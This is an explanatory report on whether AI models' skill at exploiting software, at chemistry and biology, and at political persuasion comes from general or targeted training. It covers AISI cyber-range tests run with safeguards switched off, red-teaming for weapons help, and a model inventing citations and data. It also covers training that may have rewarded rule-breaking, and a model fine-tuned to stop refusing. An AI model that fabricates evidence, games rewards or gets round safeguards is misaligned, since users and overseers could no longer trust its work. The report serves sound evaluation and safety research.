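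*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Lie, 2026) argues that language models do best on material resembling their training data, which for software means popular open-source projects, the major browsers and the Linux kernel. Nearly all of Anthropic's published examples come from such software. Schneier and Lie expect Mythos Preview to do worst on industrial control systems, medical devices, regional banking software and older embedded systems. They also warn that an attacker who knows one of these fields could supply the expertise the model lacks.

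This is a reasonable prediction, but the published results hardly test it. Obscure software may also be easier to attack because fewer people have examined it. Carlini and colleagues chose heavily audited programs partly because almost all the trivial flaws in them were already gone. A fair test would compare familiar and unfamiliar programs that experts had examined equally thoroughly.

### Small models and the same flaws

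Some security specialists doubted that Mythos Preview was much of an advance. Their most widely cited evidence came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models, most free to download.

All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder to analyse. One small model worked out the whole problem and another came close, but a third, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, classified the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort concluded that no model is best at every security task and that the system around a model matters more than the model.

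Critics objected that AISLE had done the hardest part for the models. An operating system has millions of lines of code, and much of the work of finding a flaw is deciding where to look. AISLE gave the models the function that contained each flaw and explained where the function's data came from. For OpenBSD, it also drew their attention to the type of comparison that contained the mistake. The security company Semgrep gave larger models, including Opus 4.6, only the files that contained the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities, but none identified either flaw.

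Anthropic also narrowed the search, though less. It had Mythos Preview itself rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and each later run concentrated on one file. Nobody told the model which function was at fault.

Fort says the experiments do not show small models finding and exploiting flaws on their own. AISLE also asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They gave sensible general answers, but when told about a practical obstacle, none found the solution Mythos Preview had used. Several proposed alternatives, which AISLE did not test. Explaining how an exploit might work is much easier than producing one that runs.

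### False alarms

A reader pointed out another problem with AISLE's test. One of the small models still reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after its developers had fixed it. Fort then gave six models both versions of the function, three times each. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code but reported a nonexistent flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the fixed code, and only one model was right every time.

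This matters because most code has no serious flaw. Suppose a share r of functions are vulnerable, a model flags a share s of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of the sound ones. The share of its alarms that are real is then

r·s / (r·s + (1 − r)·f)

If one function in a thousand is vulnerable, and a model has the combined rates of AISLE's six models (s = 1, f = 2/3), only about one alarm in 670 is real. The figure would probably be better for ordinary code, since a fixed function looks more like a flawed one than most code does. Still, a model that recognises every flaw can raise so many false alarms that it is of little use to a programmer who has to check its reports.

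Schneier and Lie complain that Anthropic did not publish the equivalent figure for Mythos Preview. Anthropic did report that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but those reports had already been through some checking, so the figure doesn't show how often the unfiltered output was wrong. For errors in how a program handles memory, an automatic tool can confirm that a crash is real, and Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen a false positive of this kind in FFmpeg. They acknowledge that they are much less able to check logic errors, such as a login page that lets in someone it should refuse.

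### What curl and Firefox suggest

Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, and reported four others that turned out to be false. Curl is one of the most heavily audited software projects in the world, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI reports that curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems any better than earlier tools.

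The result is a useful corrective, but a single program that many tools had already searched is a poor test for comparing them. If few flaws remain, a much better tool will find only slightly more than an average one. Mozilla had a better experience using Mythos Preview on Firefox and rated it equal to elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new class of flaw.

Across 21 large organisations, disclosures of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI warns against attributing the whole increase to a better model. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use to organisations that searched their software for flaws, and older models might also have found far more with that much funding.

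Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting software flaws, but that its advance in discovering them was uncertain. On an index of about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, the model was around seven months ahead of the earlier trend. No comparable benchmark of discovery could still distinguish between the best models. The two skills also help each other, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI suspects that the model's main advantages in discovery were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

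Some of the disagreement came from comparing different versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had an early version and a much stronger one, which it released to its partners in April. The early version was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on security tests, so people who saw no great difference between the two companies' models were often right about the version they had in mind.

### The British government's tests

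AISI tested Mythos Preview independently of Anthropic. AISI's simplest tests are puzzles in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to take over from a starting point inside them. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A second range, Cooling Tower, imitates the network of an industrial plant. Mythos Preview did not finish it, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is not evidence that the model is weak at attacking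 industrial systems.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Nobody defended the networks in these simulations, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

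By the autumn, these tests had become too easy. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier ranges contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy had stronger defences and no planned way in. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

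Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the public could not expect the same results. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), still no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

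The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real systems rather than simulated networks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved none of the challenges in the hardest category but 86 of 226 overall, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Astra models are general-purpose, unlike OpenAI's specialised GPT-6 Cyber. Their results confirm that a general-purpose model can become highly skilled at attacking networks, and that Anthropic's models are not the only ones with this skill. The results do not show whether OpenAI trained the Astra models for it.

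### Was it a by-product?

Anthropic attributes the skill to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Carlini and colleagues add that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. This is plausible, since both tasks require working out what a program actually does, rather than what its author intended, and then testing ideas until one works.

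Small gains at each step could also produce a large jump in the number of working exploits, as in the eight-step task discussed earlier. If an exploit has 20 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 77% to 96% makes the model more than eighty times as likely to complete it. Nobody has measured the actual success rates per step, but the Firefox result does not by itself require any special training.

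The OSS-Fuzz results are consistent with this explanation, because the older models also caused many minor crashes and fell behind mainly on the most severe ones. XBOW, a company that tests websites for security flaws, provides further support. It found that Mythos Preview had a substantial lead over GPT-5.5 when both models had to work from a site's code alone. A better understanding of code would produce that lead, but training on security problems in code could too.

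An AI researcher outside Anthropic, who stressed having no inside information, has argued that the company probably did train Mythos Preview on cyberattacks. The main evidence is that the model improved enormously at security, considerably at programming and less in most other areas. The researcher argues that making a model larger usually brings modest gains across many fields, while a sharp gain in one field usually means that the developer rewarded practice in it.

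Security would suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards very well, because there is a vast supply of software to practise on and checking whether an attack has worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic already had systems for training models to write software, and it could have turned the security tests from its safety assessments into training tasks.

These are good reasons to think that Anthropic could have trained for the skill, but they are not evidence that it did. An uneven profile doesn't prove targeted training either. Huan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, and it brought large gains in planning but very small ones on healthcare questions. When a task has several steps that must all succeed, an even improvement can also produce uneven scores. However, in experiments on six fields, Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that transfer between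 fields was weaker on hard tests than on easy ones, and writing exploits is hard.

The pace of progress provides mixed evidence. AISI measures how long a human expert would need to complete the tasks that models can do with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months for security tasks since late 2024. A similar calculation for software engineering, based on results from the research non-profit METR, gave 4.2 months. One would expect such similar rates if general programming ability drove progress in both fields.

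Mythos Preview then went well above the security trend, but including it in the software figures only shortened the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4. This is weak evidence of an extra gain in security, because adding one model to a long trend seldom changes it much. Mythos Preview also solved all of AISI's longest security tasks, so AISI could not measure its limit. GPT-5.5 exceeded the security trend too, so any special cause would have to apply to two companies.

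Others suspect that the model learned some of the skill because its training sometimes rewarded it for breaking rules.

Anthropic's wording would also be accurate if the company had rewarded the model for finding and repairing flaws but never for exploiting them. The model's skill at writing exploits would then be a by-product of security training rather than general training.

There is a fairly good case that the ability to find flaws arose without being trained for. Small models from several developers can recognise a serious flaw in a piece of code, and it would be surprising if all of those developers had trained for it. But the large advance was in exploiting flaws, and the published evidence on that fits general improvement, dedicated training or accidental practice about equally well.

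### Evidence that could decide it

A full list of the tasks that Anthropic rewarded would be the most direct evidence. If some of them required the model to attack software, it was trained specifically to do so. If none did, the model might still have had similar practice from breaking rules in ways that were rewarded. Checking this would require records of what the model did during training, as well as what its developers asked for.

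Tests at successive points in training would also help. If the ability to write exploits came from general improvement, it should have risen along with programming skill. A sudden rise when security tasks entered the training would suggest dedicated practice, and a rise that followed the amount of rewarded rule-breaking would suggest accidental practice. AISI's tests of two versions of Mythos Preview are a first step. But outsiders don't know what training took place between the two versions, and with ten attempts each, an increase from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be chance.

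How quickly other developers catch up probably won't show whether the ability came from dedicated training. The argument that it did included a forecast that downloadable models could reach a similar level within about a year, because they would mainly need a set of training tasks, not an exceptionally large model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that such models were four to seven months behind in security, down from six to ten. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether they will match the more recent jumps. If they do, general progress in programming could explain it as well as dedicated training could.

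The strongest test would be to retrain the same model with one part of its training removed, as Briakou and colleagues did when they removed translations from PaLM's data. One version would train without security tasks, and another would train in environments that never rewarded breaking the rules. This would be extremely expensive at the size of Mythos Preview. Smaller models would be cheaper to train, but they might depend more on direct practice, just as the smaller version of PaLM depended more on translations. Anthropic has since left cyber tasks out of the training of some Opus models, which provides part of this comparison, though those models also differ from Mythos in other ways.

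## How far does general training reach in chemistry and biology?

A model's ability in chemistry and biology is harder to judge than its ability to write software exploits. A program can check whether an exploit works, but experiments eventually require someone to measure out liquids or keep cells alive, and most tests of language models stop well before that point. A test may measure whether a model remembers facts, can work out why an experiment failed, can operate laboratory equipment through software, or helps a person do better at the bench. Models have progressed very unevenly across these abilities, so a claim of "expert-level" science means little unless the reader knows which ability it refers to.

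### What models know about chemistry

The best-known test of chemical knowledge is ChemBench, which Adrian Mirza and colleagues published in 2025 to compare models with human chemists. The review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes its 2,788 questions as covering knowledge, reasoning, calculation and chemical intuition. On average, the best models outscored the best chemists who took part. Such a broad test favours models because they are trained on textbooks from across chemistry, while a working chemist knows one part of the subject well.

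*A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* (2026) reports that the leading model, OpenAI's o1, scored 64% overall. The best score on general chemistry was 93%, but on toxicity and safety it was about 48%. Models were also overconfident, and the review lists calibration among the weaknesses of even the leading ones. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. The problem is worst in a subject like toxicity, where the models scored lowest and a chemist most needs a warning that an answer is doubtful.

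Human experts scored 43.3% on WMDP-Chemistry, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to chemical weapons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that every leading model it tested scored significantly higher. Textbooks, papers and forums contain a lot of chemistry, so pretraining should produce this kind of knowledge whether or not a developer wants it.

Newer models can also read chemical structures. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) gave 13 models 800 questions about molecules written in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a line of text. The models had to count rings or estimate molecular weight, for example, without tools. Claude Opus 5 scored about 96%. Claude Fable 5 did about as well once Opus 5 had answered the questions that Fable's safeguards blocked. Writing the notation is apparently harder. Claude Mythos 5 is the same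 model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, and chemists who tested it complained that it could not produce or check correct SMILES, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair.

### Working out why an experiment failed

The Virology Capabilities Test, by Jasper Götting and colleagues (2025), comes closer to laboratory work. It consists of practical questions, many with images, about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. In the original results, as reported in the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-specialties, with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, which put it ahead of 94% of the experts.

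This is a fairer comparison than ChemBench, because the experts stayed within their own fields. The specialists' average of 22% may reflect the scoring. A question can have several correct answers, and the usual scoring gives credit only for selecting exactly the right set. If a question lists five statements, a person who judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole question right 22% of the time. Someone who is right about 85% of single statements gets 44%. So o3 may have been only moderately better than the virologists at judging each statement, even though its score was twice as high.

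The human score also depends on the version of the test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a human average of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, one of the organisations behind the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out all the questions that need images, and experts score 21.1% on the rest, so images don't seem to be what makes the test hard for people.

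Later models improved on o3's result, though not steadily. Anthropic reports 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, 56% for Mythos 5 and 47% for Opus 4.8.

Models did worse against experts when they had to write their own answers. OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions about published laboratory protocols and removed the choices. Each question introduced a serious error into a protocol and described the result, and the model had to explain how to fix it. The median score among 19 scientists with PhDs was 42%, and every model OpenAI tested in August 2025, including o3, scored lower. Recognising a good explanation in a list is easier than thinking of one, which is what laboratory work requires.

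Predicting the result of a new experiment seems to be harder still. Wang and colleagues at onepot AI, a company that automates chemistry, tested language models on results from the company's laboratory that no model could have seen in training. They chose 80 reactions of each of eight common types. Half of the reactions had worked, and the models had to predict which ones. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, trained on the company's data beat every language model on seven of the eight types, and only Opus 5 beat it on the other. The strongest models did only modestly better than chance, and more time to reason did not significantly improve results.

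The comparison favours the formula because it was fitted to the same laboratory's earlier results. A chemist who had never worked there might also do worse than the formula. Still, most models outside the Claude family predicted that too many reactions would work. Chemists seldom publish their failures, so any literature the models learned from would contain far more successes.

Wang and colleagues also showed models 95 pairs of reactions that differed only in the catalyst and asked which one had worked. No model did significantly better than chance. With so few pairs, though, a model that was right 59% of the time would have been hard to tell from one that was guessing.

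### Connecting a model to laboratory equipment

In 2023, two research groups gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, tools for doing chemistry. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) built Coscientist, a system that let GPT-4 search the web, run code, read equipment manuals and send instructions to a liquid-handling robot. They first tested whether web search helped by asking models how to make seven common compounds. Every model without web search got ibuprofen wrong. With web search, GPT-4 gave an acceptable answer for ibuprofen and got full marks for four other compounds, including aspirin. On two very common compounds, it did worse than some models without web search.

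The robot was a clearer test of skill without training data. Its heating and shaking unit came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have learned the commands. Coscientist wrote a program with a wrong command, looked up the manual, corrected the mistake and ran two standard reactions. Chemical analysis found the intended product of each. People still moved the plates by hand, but they made none of the decisions. GPT-4 mostly contributed a general ability to read documentation and fix code, which it could apply to a machine it had never encountered.

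The other system, ChemCrow, gave GPT-4 access to 18 tools, including chemistry databases and software that plans syntheses. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChemCrow used a robotic platform at IBM to make an insect repellent and three known catalysts. When the platform rejected a procedure, for example because it used too little solvent, ChemCrow revised the procedure until the platform accepted it. Bran and colleagues note that a person with the same tools could probably have got the same result.

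Four expert chemists compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports scores of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. The two systems reasoned about equally well, as expected, since both used GPT-4 to reason, so most of the difference came from having accurate information. GPT-4 did better only on easy tasks whose answers it had probably memorised. When Bran and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers, it rated its own fluent but often false answers above ChemCrow's.

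Tools help less on an exam. *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* describes a more recent system that gives a model chemistry tools. The system scored 61% on ChemBench, slightly below o1's original result.

Anthropic's 2026 tests include a harder task from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. A model receives RNA sequences, each with a score from a laboratory measurement, but is not told what the score means. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that will score highly. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. On average, Mythos 5 did better than three-quarters of them at design and 90% at prediction, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any person had. The data are unpublished, so the model could not have remembered the answers. But the task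 depends mainly on programming and statistics, which general training covers well.

Running a physical laboratory also requires a model to see what is happening in it. *BEAKER* (2026), a benchmark for models that control automated chemistry laboratories, reports weaknesses in recognising laboratory scenes, turning instructions into actions and following procedures. Its developers warn against treating a good score as proof that a model can work unsupervised.

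### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that knows more virology than most virologists can also guide a beginner through an experiment. The trial, the largest of its kind, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

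Participants had to use a pipette accurately, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

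Four people with models did so (5.2%), and five without (6.6%). The difference is easily small enough to be chance (P = 0.759).

This is weak evidence that models made no difference, because almost everybody failed. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (about 12% of the model group finishing). It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The data are compatible both with models cutting the success rate to a quarter and with models multiplying it by 2.6.

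The secondary results mostly favoured the model group. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended almost every session, the gap was larger and met that threshold, but leaving out those who dropped out makes the comparison less reliable. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the model group reached the step.

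Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to a language model makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the result is better treated as an estimate to test in another trial. A modest benefit looks more likely than none, and a very large one looks unlikely for these models and users.

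The available models included o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Participants' chat records help explain why that expertise did not carry over to their lab work. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often supplied the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, errors that a virologist might have noticed but a beginner would not know to check for. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells or a careful hand movement look like. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded an image, and people who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

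Another trial found much larger gains on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of questions correctly with the internet alone and over 17% with models. The tests included the Virology Capabilities Test, and novices with models often came close to experts or beat them. Novices did about equally well with and without models on only one test, a long virology task. Most of these novices got help with the kind of question that models already answer well, whereas Hong and colleagues' participants also had to put the answers into practice.

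Newer models could change some of this. They score higher on virology questions, and fewer errors in DNA sequences would remove one of the obstacles Hong and colleagues observed. People are also getting more practice with models, and a system that watched through a camera and spotted mistakes could help beginners who don't know what to ask. Beginners would still need time to develop steady hands and patience with failed cultures. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

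### How Anthropic judges the risk

Before releasing a model, Anthropic decides whether the model has reached either of two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could significantly help people with a basic technical education to produce and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. At the higher level, CB-2, it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

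In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 judgment is partly a precaution. The company says it is hard to be fully confident that any model has reached that level, so it applies the protections unless compelling evidence shows that the model falls short. Its evidence included the virology test and two long planning tasks. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 on the planning tasks, against a warning level of 0.80. Anthropic also had specialists red-team the model by trying to get its help with dangerous projects. They judged that its answers could save even experts substantial time. These findings do not contradict the trial by Hong and colleagues, which used older models and was too small to rule out a substantial benefit.

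Anthropic called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The main reason was an exercise in planning how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them plant-disease specialists, each worked with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to produce a plan. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better plans than any of the specialist teams. Graders estimated that plans like these would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

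This suggests that Mythos 5 made up for missing specialist knowledge, but six teams is a small sample. If the ranking were random, non-specialists would still take the top two places one time in five. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how specialists and non-specialists would have compared without it. The estimate of 40 to 95 days is the graders' opinion.

Mythos 5 was the best of Anthropic's models at predicting whether altered versions of a harmless gene-therapy virus would assemble properly, even when it was given potentially misleading training data that made earlier models worse. Red-teamers called it the strongest model they had tested, and several said it did work they would otherwise have hired a consultant to do.

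However, the experts found that the model rarely produced original ideas and often chose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and continued anyway. It also invented citations and data, and presented invented figures as confidently as real ones. Anthropic had not tested any of the model's designs in a laboratory. The company concluded that Mythos 5 was just below the border, but accepted that it might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. It restricted the use of Fable 5, the public version, for advanced biology research.

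Automated tests have become less useful for deciding such cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model matched Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests and slightly beat it on some. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 stronger because of other evidence. In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". The company had updated its threshold for new weapons by August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so it may have applied slightly different standards in June and September.

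An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes how much the decision depended on tests run by people. These tests resemble real projects more closely than question sets do, but they are slow, small and hard for others to repeat.

### Do developers train for science?

Anthropic says that Opus 5 was "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". The summary of the model's system card makes no such claim about chemistry or biology. That omission is weak evidence, but there are other signs that Anthropic wants its models to be good at science. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises the models' scientific ability and offers a programme through which biomedical researchers can apply for access to Mythos. The company's system cards measure progress on organic chemistry and laboratory protocols as well as coding. OpenAI has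 built its own benchmark, FrontierScience, which includes expert-level biology questions.

Developers usually try to improve the skills they measure and sell, though they can measure and sell a skill without training for it. Anthropic also trains its models partly on private datasets whose contents it doesn't list. It would therefore be unwise to assume that the newest models became skilled in chemistry or biology without being trained for it. Some developers, by contrast, have tried to filter hazardous biology out of their training data.

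The best evidence that general training can produce such skill comes from Code World Model, Meta's research model for programming. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that it roughly matched human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test and on a similar test about human pathogens, although it did no better than other freely available models. There is no obvious reason to train a programming model to troubleshoot virology experiments, so it probably learned the biology from general text and the reasoning from both that text and code. That would fit the transfer from mathematics and code to science that Cheng, Hao and colleagues found.

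A model's ability to predict whether a reaction will work could help show when its developer has gone beyond general training. The published record contains few failed reactions, so a model is unlikely to learn this well from general text. If a new model suddenly did much better on private results like onepot's, better reasoning might be the cause, but it would be more likely that the developer had trained it on laboratory data it had bought or produced.

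## Is persuasion a by-product of general ability?

Ordinary text contains few reports of failed chemical reactions but many attempts to persuade, including newspaper columns, advertisements, speeches and internet arguments. A model could therefore learn to persuade from general training, without any special effort by its developers. Testing this is slow because no program can check whether an argument has worked. Researchers have to try it on people, usually thousands of them.

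### Measuring a change of mind

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Some then read a message or talk to a model that has instructions to argue for one side. Others, chosen at random, form a control group and get no persuasion, or chat about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is

effect = mean final rating (persuaded group) − mean final rating (control group)

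usually with an adjustment for what people thought at the start. If the averages are 60 and 50, the effect is 10 percentage points. This does not mean that one person in ten changed sides, since everybody might have moved a little. Some studies instead count how many more people end up supporting a policy, so their figures are not comparable with these. To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers ask the same people again weeks or months later.

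It is much easier to ask people how convincing a message is than to measure whether it changes their attitudes, but *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two rarely correlate. The paper criticises OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed its o1 model. OpenAI has since dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks.

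### Single messages from models of many sizes

If persuasion comes with general ability, larger models should be better at it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues and tested them in an experiment with 25,982 people. The final version appeared in the journal PNAS as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. The researchers fine-tuned the open models on the same general instructions and trained none of them to persuade. Their results fit a simple formula, where N is the number of parameters:

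effect ≈ 5.77 + 1.26 · ln(N / 37.9 billion)

Each tenfold increase in model size adds about 2.9 points, so going from 10 to 100 billion parameters adds no more than going from 1 to 10 billion did. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading models tested, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those the researchers wrote.

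Hackenburg and colleagues also scored whether each message was legible, on topic and on the right side of the argument. After they adjusted for this score, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness. They had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that small models were less persuasive mainly because they wrote badly or went off topic. The leading models already had perfect scores, so making them larger could not make them more persuasive in this way.

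### Conversations with 19 models

A model can be more persuasive in a conversation, where it can answer objections, than in a single message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about issues from a list of 707. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

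The researchers varied several things separately:

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining, same post-training | 1.83 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size | 3.50 |
| Fine-tuning open models on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.32 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.63 |
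| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that future gains in persuasiveness are more likely to come from post-training and prompting than from size. That is reasonable for the leading commercial models, among which size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), which are probably much larger. But the open models differed in computing power by a factor of about 5,000, which is worth almost 7 points at 1.83 points per tenfold increase. That is more than any other change in the table, so size added a lot to persuasiveness before other factors began to matter more.

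"Post-training" also covers two very different things here, dedicated persuasion training and a developer's own changes to its model. The 3.50-point gain came from OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025. Outsiders don't know what those changes were, so this gain can't count as evidence for dedicated persuasion training.

The researchers did train for persuasion themselves, in two ways. One was to fine-tune open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which barely helped. The other used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the first model wrote k possible replies, at least 12 of them, and the second picked

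reply = the yᵢ with the highest r(h, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, k

where h is the conversation so far and r is the predicted change. This raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that their candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference. Their ordinary post-training may also have supplied some of the same benefit already.

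In a University of Oxford announcement (2025), Hackenburg says very small models "can be fine-tuned" to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. The small model tested matched an older commercial one, but a fine-tuned GPT-4o chose its replies, so the system as a whole was not small.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with nearly the opposite result. The researchers took another 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing requests. Fine-tuning it on persuasive arguments then increased its persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations, a small to moderate gain. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added nothing measurable. The study is weaker evidence than the *Science* experiments because it had 835 participants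 split into five groups and started from a model that few people would choose to use. It does show that the benefit of dedicated fine-tuning depends on the model and the examples. GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones in this experiment, so a capable general model does not persuade people in every setting.

### Facts and personal details

Of the eight prompts in the Science experiments, the most persuasive told the model to use facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts to appeal to people's moral values, or to listen at length before arguing, did worse than the plain instruction. Models were about 0.3 points more persuasive for each additional checkable claim they made. PsyPost reports that in experiments on voters by Lin and colleagues, chatbots lost more than half their persuasive power when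 the researchers stopped them from using facts.

With newer models, however, the same information prompt had no overall advantage. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested it on seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. It slightly helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but nearly halved GPT-5's effect on the share of people who ended up on the model's side, from 20 percentage points to 11. They also warn that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general, which would make facts seem more important than they are.

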